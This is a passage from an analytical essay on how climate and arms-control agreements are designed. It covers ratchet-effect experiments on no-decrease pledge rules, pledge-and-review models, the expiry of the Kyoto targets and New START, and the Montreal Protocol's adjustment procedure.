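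The Parties did not adopt even this. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred explicitly to the transition away from fossil fuels. The EU and some small island states and least developed countries wanted the decision to include Brazil's roadmap for that transition, a voluntary initiative Brazil had started as president of the 2025 conference. The EU reportedly claimed the support of 130 countries. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group, the African Group and others objected that voluntary initiatives did not belong in a formal decision. The conference closed on 22 November, two days late, without a cover decision.

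Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, blame the EU for the collapse and note that many developing countries were willing to adopt the text despite its shortcomings. Much of their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources. Supporters of the roadmap could answer that they were only asking others to act on words every Party had accepted in Dubai. Some opponents could reply that Europeans were still buying African gas, and that a roadmap with dates and stages would go further than anything the Parties had agreed to in 2023.

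The Dubai decision still stood after the collapse, and a conference text would not have cut any emissions by itself. Even so, governments could not agree to repeat in 2026 what they had all accepted three years earlier. They adopted decisions on climate finance, adaptation and technology at the same conference, but failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions faster in this decade and on common features for NDCs, the two items most closely connected with raising pledges. Governments left Antalya with the second stocktake under way and no agreed response to the shortfall identified in the first.

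## Why a no-decrease rule can make first pledges smaller

The pledges for 2035 would cut emissions at almost the same pace as those for 2030, although under the progression rule each new pledge was supposed to go beyond the last. Technology and domestic politics explain much of this, but the rule may also have contributed, because a government has a reason to start low if it expects today's pledge to become the minimum for every later one.

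Economists call this the ratchet effect. Despite the similar name, it is not the ratchet cycle itself but one way such a cycle can go wrong. Nobody can observe what governments would have pledged without the progression rule, so researchers have studied the effect mostly in laboratory games, where they can impose a similar rule on some groups and not on others.

### Factory targets and small steps

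Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace the idea to Berliner's 1957 account of managers in centrally planned economies. A manager who produces more this year can expect the planners to set a higher target next year. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, turned this into a mathematical model in which the manager weighs the reward for doing well now against having tougher targets later.

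Market economies have the same problem. Workers on piece rates may hide how fast they can work so that their employer does not cut the rate. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial holding back in an experiment, though it nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. Gallier and Sturm also cite Amano and Ohashi (2018), who found that Japanese television manufacturers held back on energy efficiency because the rules required future sets to be at least as efficient as the best one sold in a base year.

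Under the Paris Agreement, a high pledge raises the minimum for a government's next pledge, but large actual cuts do not. A government that fears future obligations can promise little and then do more, so the ratchet effect should reduce pledges more than it reduces actual cuts. Low pledges can still do harm if other governments take them as a sign of how much to expect. Unlike factory managers, governments also fear free riding, where others benefit from their cuts while contributing little themselves.

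In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested a remedy for this fear. Two sides that do not trust each other can split a large commitment into small steps, and take each step only if the other side has kept up. Neither side risks much at any step, and each completed step gives both sides a reason to trust each other with the next.

A pledge cycle resembles Schelling's idea in that governments start with modest pledges, watch what others do and then go further. Under a no-decrease rule, however, a government that others let down can stop raising its pledge but cannot return to its original one.

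### Four players and 100 units each

Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, compared the two ideas in a simple game. Each of four players receives 100 units per round and decides how many to give to a common pot. For every unit in the pot, each player gets half a unit, whether or not that player gave anything. A player's payoff in a round is therefore

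100 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions of the group.

A contributed unit costs the giver one unit and returns only half of it, but the four players together receive two. If players give either everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Players who give 100 | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each player who gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 200 | |
| Three | 150 | 250 |
| Two | 100 | 200 |
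| One | 50 | 150 |
| None | | 100 |

The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player always earns more by giving less. Suppose three players give 100 and the fourth gives nothing. If players can lower their contributions, the three can stop giving in the next round, and the free rider's payoff drops from 250 to 100. That possible loss is the only pressure on the free rider in this game. With a no-decrease rule, the three have to keep giving 100, and the free rider can collect 250 in every remaining round.

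The three contributors are better off than if nobody gave, but a player who gives 100 alone ends up 50 units worse off. Without the no-decrease rule, that player can stop after one round, but under the rule the loss recurs every round and reaches 250 units over five rounds. Opening with 20 would lose 10 units a round, or 50 in total. A player willing to lose 50 units to find out whether the others will cooperate can therefore open with 100 if there is no rule, but with only 20 if there is one.

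The rule makes players more cautious if they are willing to give as long as others do. Economists call these players conditional cooperators, and they are common in experiments. The rule would not affect entirely selfish players, who would give nothing in either version.

### One decision per round or five

Gallier and colleagues recruited 368 participants through the University of Cologne's laboratory and had them play online in 92 groups. Each group stayed together for five rounds. In about half of the groups, contributions could not fall from one round to the next. The researchers also varied how often participants decided. Some made a single decision per round, while others made five, each time adding to what they had already given from the same 100 units. The average contributions were:

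| | First round | Last round | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per round, no rule | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision per round, no-decrease rule | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions per round, no rule | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions per round, no-decrease rule | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

With one decision per round, participants under the no-decrease rule started by giving less than half as much as the others and finished by giving more than three times as much. Over the whole game, participants gave about the same with or without the rule, and the small difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows a clear ratchet effect at the start, but not that the rule raised or lowered cooperation overall. The researchers had chosen the number of groups to detect the effect of more frequent decisions, and their early sessions suggested that any overall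 effect of the rule would be too small to find.

The length of the game affects this comparison. Over five rounds, the average participant gave about 158 units without the rule and 144 with it. If everyone had repeated their last contribution in a sixth round, the totals would have been 169 without the rule and 179 with it. But participants who expected more rounds might have started even lower under the rule, because their first contribution would have bound them for longer. Without the rule, contributions may have been low at the end partly because participants knew the game was nearly over, whereas an agreement with no end date has no final round.

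Deciding more often in each round nearly doubled contributions, with or without the rule. Participants gave little at a time, on average 17.7 units in the first decision of a round without the rule, but the amounts fell only slowly and added up to much more. Participants were also less exposed, because their contributions stayed closer to those of the others. In the groups without the rule, the middle half of the gaps between a participant's contribution and the average of the others spanned 35 units with one decision per round and about 6 with five.

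Smaller gaps between contributions help because people react more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. With one decision per round and no rule, participants who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Large gaps therefore tend to lower the group's total.

These results support Schelling's idea of small steps. Participants with five decisions could not take back what they had given earlier in the round, even in the groups without the no-decrease rule, yet they still cooperated more. Giving small amounts irrevocably apparently did not deter them much. The no-decrease rule seems to make people more cautious because it also commits them to future giving. A participant who gives 40 units now must give at least 40 in every later round, whatever the others do.

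Gallier and colleagues conclude that more frequent commitments would be a strategic advance for the Paris Agreement. They may be right, but yearly pledges would not automatically reproduce the conditions of their experiment. Participants saw accurate figures for everyone's contributions before deciding again, whereas governments' transparency reports describe emissions from about two years earlier. Participants could make an extra decision in a few seconds, but ministries had trouble preparing a pledge in fourteen months. Governments would also have to divide their commitments into smaller steps, because making the same large decision more often would leave them as exposed as before.

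### Learning to be cautious

Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment is the strongest evidence that a no-decrease rule can do harm. They invited 340 participants to a laboratory in Magdeburg in 2019 and used different payoffs, so that a selfish player would give 15 of 100 units per period and the group would do best if everyone gave 90. Their measure of cooperation counts 15 units as 0% and 90 units as 100%. One set of groups had no rule, a second could not lower their contributions, and a third had to raise them every period, which is closer to the progression expected under the Paris Agreement.

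| Rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| At least as much as before | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Strictly more than before | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Both rules roughly halved cooperation, although neither should have changed the total under the standard assumption of selfish players. Whether contributions had to rise or only had to stay level made no measurable difference.

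Each group played the five-period game five times in a row, starting from zero each time, so Gallier and Sturm could observe how participants learned. In the first game, cooperation averaged 47% without a rule and 35% where contributions had to rise. By the fifth game, it had fallen to 34% and 10%, respectively. Under both rules, participants who had given more than the rest of their group in one game held back in the next, whereas without a rule that experience made hardly any difference. This learning may partly explain why the harm was greater than in the Cologne experiment, where participants played only once.

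Two older experiments described by Gallier and Sturm, one by Dorsey (1992) and one by Kurzban and colleagues (2001), seem to contradict these findings, because participants contributed more when they could revise their pledges only upwards. But those participants revised their pledges continuously during each period, only the final pledge counted, and pledges did not carry over to the next period. An upward-only rule may therefore help while governments negotiate a single round of pledges but do harm when it carries over to the next round.

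### A minimum for everyone

If contributors are cautious because of free riders, a minimum that applies to everyone should help. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a stage to Gallier and Sturm's game. Before the first period, each participant proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest of the four proposals applied to the whole group. After that, nobody could reduce their contributions.

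A high proposal is safe if players are bound only to the lowest proposal. In the simpler Cologne game, a player who proposes 100 when someone else proposes 20 has to give only 20. When all four players give the same amount, each earns 100 units plus that amount, so nobody gains by proposing less than the others.

Cooperation averaged 49.3% with a binding minimum, compared with 24.5% under the no-decrease rule alone. It was also somewhat higher than without any rule, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. In the other version, participants were told only that they "should" give at least the minimum. Cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher than under the no-decrease rule alone, but only 18 groups played this version, so the difference could be due to chance.

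At first, the non-binding minimum worked about as well as the binding one. Then some participants gave less than the agreed amount, and others responded by giving less too. By the third of the five games, cooperation had fallen to 28.5% in groups with a non-binding minimum, while it had reached 53.4% in groups with a binding one.

Alt and colleagues consider a binding minimum hard to impose on sovereign states and treat it mainly as a benchmark. The lowest proposal also becomes a bigger problem as the group grows, because four students might all be cooperative, but at least one of nearly 200 governments will almost certainly propose nothing. Oil exporters and low-lying islands would also have to agree on what counts as an equal contribution.

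Their study is only partly independent evidence for the ratchet effect, because they reused 57 groups from Gallier and Sturm's experiment. Cooperation was also lower under the no-decrease rule in their new sessions, but those included too few groups to establish the difference statistically.

### Grades from other players

A pledge cycle also includes reviews, and these could raise pledges even if the no-decrease rule does not. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, studied reviews without such a rule. They divided 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. Each chip contributed gave every group member a small benefit. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only at 100.

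Each group chose a collective target, then its members made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three versions of the game, members also graded one another from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), as in German schools, either after pledging, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

The reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. When participants knew they would receive grades at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without a review, though this increase was not quite statistically significant, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. Reviews at the other two points had no clear effect on contributions.

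When participants graded one another right after pledging, they gave better grades for higher pledges, since they had nothing else to judge. When they graded at the end, they could compare pledges with contributions, and they gave worse grades to people who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. A government that expects others to check its results may therefore prefer a modest pledge, even without a no-decrease rule.

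The global stocktake is a weaker review than this because it does not grade individual governments. However, a minister may care more about criticism at home than a student cares about an anonymous grade.

In a later experiment, reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), 371 participants in Singapore chose how much to produce, knowing that production raised everyone's risk of disaster. Some could pledge limits, vote on them and decide whether to join the agreement, and some of these paid a penalty for every unit above their pledge. In some versions, they also awarded one another reputation points. Most joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too modest to reduce emissions, even with penalties or reputation points. Rogelj observed much the same among governments.

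Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation*, found that groups that started with an easier task did not build trust for a harder one. This is evidence against the more optimistic versions of Schelling's idea. Small steps seem to help when they limit what a contributor can lose at each stage, but early success with an easy task may not teach people much about how others will behave when the stakes rise.

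### Students in a short game are not states

Hour-long games may be limited evidence of how governments behave. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, reviewed 165 sources on climate games and found that 92 of the studies used only students. Most games started with no existing cooperation and no communication between players, whereas governments had negotiated for decades before they wrote their first NDCs. In most games, people cooperated by giving money, but climate policy often requires them to stop doing something profitable. Two studies found that cooperation in a game may be a poor guide to whether the same people will pay for real carbon credits.

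Enforcement is the most important difference between the experiments and the Paris Agreement for the ratchet effect. Participants in the experiments could not enter a lower contribution, but a government can miss its target, file a weak pledge or leave the agreement. According to Alt and colleagues, more than half of the updated NDCs around the time of the 2021 Glasgow conference did not meet the progression requirement. Governments that know they can escape the rule have less reason to be cautious at the start, but the rule also does less to keep their later pledges up. If courts follow the International Court of Justice and treat progression as a duty, governments could become more cautious in their first pledges, and the rule could do more to keep later ones up.

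Governments also change between rounds, while the students in these experiments had no successors. A minister who will be out of office before the next round may not worry about the minimum that today's pledge creates. One who supports climate policy may even want a high minimum to bind a less enthusiastic successor. In that case, the no-decrease rule would make the first pledge larger, which these experiments could not test.

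Results may also be worse among states than among students. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the temptation to free ride generally grows with the size of the group. Their participants also had perfect information about one another's contributions, and a pledged chip meant the same thing to everyone, whereas NDCs come in different units and leave more room for suspicion.

The experiments are therefore most useful for identifying a mechanism. They show that people who would otherwise cooperate start lower when they cannot decrease later, but a difference of 25 units in Cologne is weak evidence about the size of a national climate target. Cautious pledges by real governments fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a minister who fears the embarrassment of missing a target would also choose an easy one.

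### When one country's effort makes the next one cheaper

In all these games, contributing costs the same however much others have already given. The political scientist Thomas Hale thinks this is often wrong for climate policy. In Good Authority in 2020, he argued that early investment in renewable energy by leaders such as Germany and California lowered prices for everyone. Many governments also act for their own reasons, such as cleaner air or energy security. On this view, which Hale calls catalytic cooperation, the main obstacle is the lack of a reason to start, rather than free riding.

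In the Cologne game, a contributed unit costs the giver 1 and returns 0.5, so a selfish player gives nothing. If earlier contributions reduced the cost to 0.4, the same player would gain 0.1 for each unit given and would want to give everything, whatever the others did. A no-decrease rule would not deter this player from giving, because they would want to give at least the minimum anyway. The rule would also achieve little, except perhaps to prevent a later government from reversing course.

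Hale sees regular pledges and reviews as a way to get governments started and make further action more attractive later. The rapid growth of solar and wind power supports the cost part of this argument, but does not show that pledges caused the growth. Hale also concedes that the agreement cannot coerce laggards, and expects fossil fuel industries and the countries that depend on them to fight harder as the transition threatens their survival. Where clean technology remains expensive, as in parts of steelmaking and shipping, governments can still be held to pledges they cannot lower.

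### Many small pledges or a few large ones

Voluntary pledges may also be worth having because more countries are willing to join. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, modelled this by asking how much weight each country gives to the others' interests when it sets its pledge. In a joint negotiation like the one for the Kyoto Protocol, that weight, *w*, is 1, because each country's concessions depend on everyone else's. Under pledge and review it is lower. If *n* countries take part, each pledges cuts, beyond what it would have made anyway, in proportion to

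*w* × (*n* − 1).

When membership is fixed, pledge and review does badly. Among 21 countries, each would pledge 20 units in a joint negotiation but only 2 under pledge and review if *w* were 0.1.

The result changes if countries can stay out. Membership is costly because a member has to cut more than it would choose on its own, and a larger membership means larger cuts for each. In Harstad's model, countries join until

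*n* = 1 + 2/*w*.

A joint negotiation then attracts only 3 countries, which pledge 2 units each, for a total of 6. With *w* at 0.1, 21 countries join and also pledge 2 units each, for a total of 42. Demanding less of each member brings in enough additional countries to raise the total. Harstad offers this as an explanation for why governments moved from the Kyoto approach to the Paris approach.

This advantage depends on how many countries would join a demanding agreement anyway. Harstad uses as an example a value of *w* that would produce 195 members under pledge and review. If 28 or fewer countries were committed to joining in either case, they would prefer pledge and review, but 37 committed countries would prefer a joint negotiation. The agreement members prefer may not be best for the climate, however. By the same formulas, 28 countries negotiating jointly would cut 756 units in total,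 almost twice the 390 units that 195 countries would cut under pledge and review. The 28 prefer the broader agreement because they would have to cut much less themselves.

Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, used a related model and reached a conclusion less favourable to pledge and review. They also found that it attracts more members, but in many of the economies they considered, the much larger cuts per country under a Kyoto-style agreement outweighed the wider membership. The case for voluntary pledges therefore depends on assumptions about costs and willingness to join that are hard to check.

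Harstad's model has no rule against lowering pledges, so it cannot show whether such a rule is wise. But it does suggest that very frequent rounds discourage investment. A country that invests in clean technology can expect the others to ask more of it in the next round, and the model predicts that extra investment will disappear as that round approaches. Long commitments, however, prevent countries from raising their pledges once technology has improved. The ideal length balances these two effects, and in the model it is the same for joint negotiation and for pledge and review.

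### Separate choices within a pledge cycle

The designers of a pledge cycle can choose most of its parts independently, and the evidence favours some of them more than others:

| Design choice | What the results favour | Main doubt for states |
|---|---|---|
| May a pledge fall below the last one? | Allowing some retreat when others do not contribute | Governments could use this as an excuse to weaken pledges |
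| How often do members pledge? | Frequent, small commitments | Slow reporting, costly preparation and less investment |
| Is there a common minimum? | A binding one | The least willing state sets the level, and enforcement is difficult |
| Do members review one another? | Reviewing results as well as promises | The effect on contributions is small and uncertain |
| Who sets the commitments? | Each state, if this brings in many more members | A smaller group might cut more in total |

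A cycle can also require rising effort without tying each member's minimum to its own last pledge. Gallier and Sturm cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2020) in which the researchers set the required contributions. Groups whose requirement started low and rose gradually were especially successful. Participants could not lower later requirements by contributing less early on, so they did not have the incentive to hold back that causes the ratchet effect. However, the experiment rewarded participants only if everyone met the requirement, which gave them less opportunity to free ride than countries have in climate policy.

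The Montreal Protocol's reduction milestones work similarly, since countries know years ahead how much they will have to cut, whatever they do in the meantime. But governments have to negotiate such a schedule jointly, which national pledges were meant to avoid.

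## What happens when commitments have an end date

Governments that negotiate limits often give them an end date. As the date approaches, they have to extend the limits, replace them or let them lapse. The Kyoto Protocol's first emission targets expired at the end of 2012 and the New START caps on American and Russian nuclear arms in February 2026, both without a binding replacement ready.

### An amendment in force for one day

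The Kyoto Protocol is a permanent treaty whose targets had an end date. Article 3 committed industrialised countries to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012, and left targets for later periods to amendments. The Paris Agreement is also a permanent treaty with temporary targets, so the two are more alike than the usual contrast suggests. They differ mainly in how a new target replaces an old one. A Paris Party files its next pledge itself, whereas the Kyoto Parties had to adopt an amendment together and then wait for three quarters of their governments to ratify it.

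The Kyoto Protocol's drafters expected that negotiating new targets would take time, so Article 3.9 required the Parties to start at least seven years before the first period ended. They started on schedule, in Montreal in late 2005, and planned to finish in Copenhagen in 2009, but the talks there collapsed. They did not agree to have a second period until Durban in 2011. They adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, about three weeks before the first targets ran out. It covered 2013 to 2020 and aimed for average emissions at least 18% below the 1990 level.

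By then several countries had dropped out. The United States had never ratified the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained Parties but refused new targets. Japan's government argued that a treaty without limits for the United States and China covered too little of the world's emissions to be worth prolonging. The countries that took new targets, mostly members of the EU, produced roughly 15% of global emissions. The step from 5% to 18% was therefore less impressive than it looks, especially as the EU had already legislated in 2009 for the 20% cut it promised in Doha.

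The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took nearly eight years to ratify. It needed acceptance by 144 of the 192 Parties, and the 144th acceptance arrived on 2 October 2020. Under the protocol's 90-day rule, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, so the new targets were binding under international law only on the last day of the eight-year period they covered.

The gap probably did little harm to the climate. The EU and several other governments carried out their targets in the meantime, mainly because their own laws required it. Most of the missing ratifications had to come from developing countries, which had no targets under the amendment and little reason to hurry. But a government that changed its mind in 2015 could have dropped its target without breaching a treaty in force. The delay also meant that the amendment's best new feature, a quick procedure for tightening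 targets between rounds, became law only a few hours before the targets expired. Under this procedure, a Party could tighten its own target unless more than three quarters of the Parties voting objected.

The Parties never negotiated a third period, because the first Paris pledges had already taken over.

### New START, from late start to expiry

New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. Its official text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Article XIV set a ten-year term and permitted one extension of up to five years.

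Liang and Kimball (2026) recount in *New START on the Brink* that START I, the predecessor of New START, expired on 5 December 2009 while the two governments were still negotiating. The two governments signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. For the fourteen months between the treaties, neither side could rely on the old inspections. A 2002 treaty still imposed a looser cap of 2,200 warheads, but it had no verification rules of its own. The general in charge of American strategic forces told Congress that without the new treaty, Russia would be unconstrained and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing".

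Replacing the old treaty also required the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. A group of senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan to modernise American nuclear weapons, and the Obama administration offered revised plans to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Kyl still voted against it.

New START's ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021. The first Trump administration had been reluctant to extend the treaty because it wanted China in the talks. Joe Biden took office on 20 January, and on 3 February he and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the maximum it allowed. Because the treaty already provided for the extension, Biden did not have to seek the Senate's approval again.

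Verification broke down long before the limits expired. The treaty entitled each side to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to *New START at a Glance*, a guide from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. Both governments halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them and in February 2023 suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, although it promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its data and refusing Russian inspectors.

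NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, notes that the United States could not confirm in three consecutive compliance reports that Russia was within the warhead limit. Liang and Kimball quote the State Department's judgement that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

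The treaty could not be extended a second time. The two governments could have amended it, but an amendment would have needed ratification, as the treaty itself had. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits informally for one more year. President Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally replied, and later told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called for a new and better treaty the same day. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which American officials did not confirm.

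Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Russia can change this policy without breaching any agreement. Neither country now has a treaty right to inspect the other's bases or receive its data. The joint commission that settled disputes and the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites have also ended. The two countries still notify each other of missile launches under other arrangements, according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, which draws on interviews with four arms control experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

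On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it also gave no timetable. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026).

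The end date does not fully explain this. Russia stopped inspections while the treaty still had years to run, and it could have done the same under a permanent one. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, and the United States still withdrew from it in 2002. But the end date did make leaving easier. A government that wanted to withdraw from New START early had to give three months' notice and name the "extraordinary events" that threatened its supreme interests, whereas neither government had to justify letting the treaty expire in February 2026.

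### Expiring limits and Paris pledges compared

| | Kyoto targets | New START | Paris pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage between rounds | Almost eight years without binding targets | No limits since February 2026 | Old and new pledges overlap |
| Who can block an update | Any Party could refuse a target for itself, and 49 of 192 could keep an amendment out of force | Either government, or 34 US senators in the case of a new treaty | Nobody can block another Party's pledge |
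| Can commitments fall? | Yes, to nothing | Yes, to nothing | The progression rule says no, but nobody enforces it |
| Pressure from the date | Strong for adopting targets, weak for ratifying them | Strong in 2021, weak in 2026 | Weak |
| Trading concessions | Yes | Yes | Mostly limited to finance |

Paris does best on coverage, but governments could have negotiated joint limits that also overlap. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major powers' warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years and would then have continued until a member gave two years' notice (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. Kyoto's drafters could likewise have kept the first targets in force until new ones replaced them. Some governments would then have had a reason to stall, since the old targets suited them better than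 any likely replacement, but the others would have kept some limits during the delay.

Under the Paris design, countries cannot veto each other's updates, but they also have no way to make a reluctant Party pledge more. With joint limits, a government can at least refuse to sign until others commit to more. The loss of this leverage matters most when there are few members. If the United States had unilaterally raised its warhead cap under a pledge system, Russia would have gained little from being free to publish its own figure.

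When a commitment expires, a country may be left with no effective limit on its emissions. Kyoto's negotiators tried to prevent this for countries that accepted new targets. The Doha Amendment cancelled any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010, multiplied by the eight years of the new period. This stopped a country whose economy had collapsed after 1990 from using an easy target to let its emissions grow. The Doha rule was based on actual emissions, which the Paris progression rule does not consider, but it did not affect countries that refused a target.

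The possibility that commitments will fall when they expire also has an advantage. In the laboratory games about the ratchet effect, people started with low contributions because whatever they gave became the minimum they could give later. A government has less reason to start with a cautious limit if that limit will expire. The advantage is smaller in practice because negotiators usually treat the old limit as the starting point for the next one.

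A deadline puts pressure on governments only if they fear what comes after it. In 2021 the American and Russian presidents both wanted to keep the New START limits, and the treaty was extended with two days left. Five years later the American president was willing to let the limits expire. Kyoto's deadline pushed ministers to adopt the Doha Amendment on time but put no pressure on the parliaments that had to ratify it. Under Paris, a government that misses a filing date keeps its old pledge, so it has little to fear from being late.

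The clearest advantage of joint negotiation is that it allows bargaining. In Durban, the EU agreed to a second Kyoto period in exchange for a promise by all countries, including China and the United States, to negotiate an agreement by 2015 that would apply to everyone. That promise led to the Paris Agreement. The Obama administration also made a trade with the Senate, agreeing to fund new weapons in return for limits on deployed ones. Paris pledges offer fewer chances to bargain because each government writes its own. Bargains also often fail. The EU offered to deepen its 2020 emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other countries made comparable efforts, but never judged that they had.

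### What an end date makes possible

A short commitment is easier to accept when nobody knows how circumstances will change. Suppose a limit is worth 10 units a year to a government. Each year there is a 10% chance that circumstances change for good, after which the same limit costs it 30 units a year. In year *t*, the expected value of the limit is

40 × 0.9^(*t* − 1) − 30.

The limit's yearly value to the government starts at 10 units and turns negative in the fourth year. The total is about 14 units over five years but about −39 over ten, so the government would gain by signing for five years and lose by signing for ten. A stricter limit usually leaves a government worse off if circumstances become unfavorable, which is why governments might accept severe restrictions for a few years that they would refuse permanently.

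A withdrawal clause has a similar effect. If the government in the example could withdraw freely as soon as circumstances changed, it could accept a commitment of any length. In practice, withdrawal requires notice and damages a government's reputation, so an end date still has some value. An end date also makes the commitment more credible while it lasts, because a government whose obligations end after five years has less reason to withdraw in the third. New START had both an end date and a withdrawal clause, and neither country used the clause.

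Letting a commitment end also gives governments a chance to correct its mistakes. Kyoto assigned targets based on a 1992 division between rich and poor countries. By 2012 China was the largest emitter and had no target. Japan and others refused to continue on those terms, which pushed governments towards an agreement that covered every country. An amendment might have done the same, but China would have had to agree to it, and China had little reason to agree while the old targets bound only other countries.

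American officials made a similar case against prolonging New START. The treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or include China. China's arsenal has nearly tripled since 2020 to a little over 600 warheads, according to the US estimate that NTI cites. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the limits were designed for another time. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated", DW reported.

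These complaints about the treaty are serious, but they do not show that letting it lapse was a good way to fix it. Ten months later, China has not agreed to limits, and Russia is no longer obliged to keep them. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept a cap because its arsenal is a fraction of the size of the other two, which each hold more than 5,000 warheads. Trump says the Chinese respond to requests to stop building by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. One hopeful sign, noted by the Arms Control Association, is that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Ten months without a successor would not be alarming if negotiations were under way, as they were during the fourteen-month gap after START I.

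Letting a commitment expire may correct one error but lead to another that is harder to reverse. CFR cites some estimates that the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads from storage within a decade, bringing its total to more than twice the New START limit. Russia has even more in reserve. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that either Russia or China would leave an American increase unanswered. A future treaty would then have to begin by undoing the build-up. According to RFE/RL, Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, expects either a new kind of arms control that includes China or a three-way arms race, and considers the race more likely at present.

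Finke raises a related problem with fixed terms for limits on AI. Companies confident that the limits won't be renewed could spend the final years preparing to expand as soon as they end, and lobbyists would have a date to organise around. The United States made similar preparations under New START. In 2025, while the treaty was still in force, Congress set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that had been closed to comply with it. The sum is small by Pentagon standards, and preparing was legal, but a limit that everybody expects to end soon may already have less effect on plans.

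### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoids the hardest part of choosing between permanent and expiring limits. Its controls have no end date, but the Parties can tighten them for everyone through a procedure called adjustment, which does not require another round of ratification.

Article 6 requires the Parties to assess their controls at least every four years, using expert panels' reports on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Any Party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate six months before the meeting that decides on it. Delegates first try to reach consensus. If they fail, Article 2.9 allows a vote, which requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries present and most of the developed ones. The decision binds every Party, including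 those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends formal notice.

The Parties used this power quickly on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans:

| Year of decision | What developed countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1987, original treaty | Halve consumption from the 1986 level by mid-1998 |
| 1990, adjustment in London | End it by 2000 |
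| 1992, adjustment in Copenhagen | End it by 1996 |

An expert assessment preceded each adjustment. The 1991 assessment, for instance, found that the ozone layer was thinning over populated latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. Governments responded the following year by bringing the end date forward by four years.

In June 1990, delegates at the London meeting adjusted existing controls and also adopted an amendment that countries had to ratify. This allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. The adjustments became binding on all Parties on 7 March 1991, about eight months later. The amendment, which was needed to add new substances, entered into force on 10 August 1992, after more than two years, and at first bound only the countries that had ratified it. Adjustment was therefore about three times as fast. It was still much slower than filing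 a Paris pledge, but it changed every Party's obligations at once.

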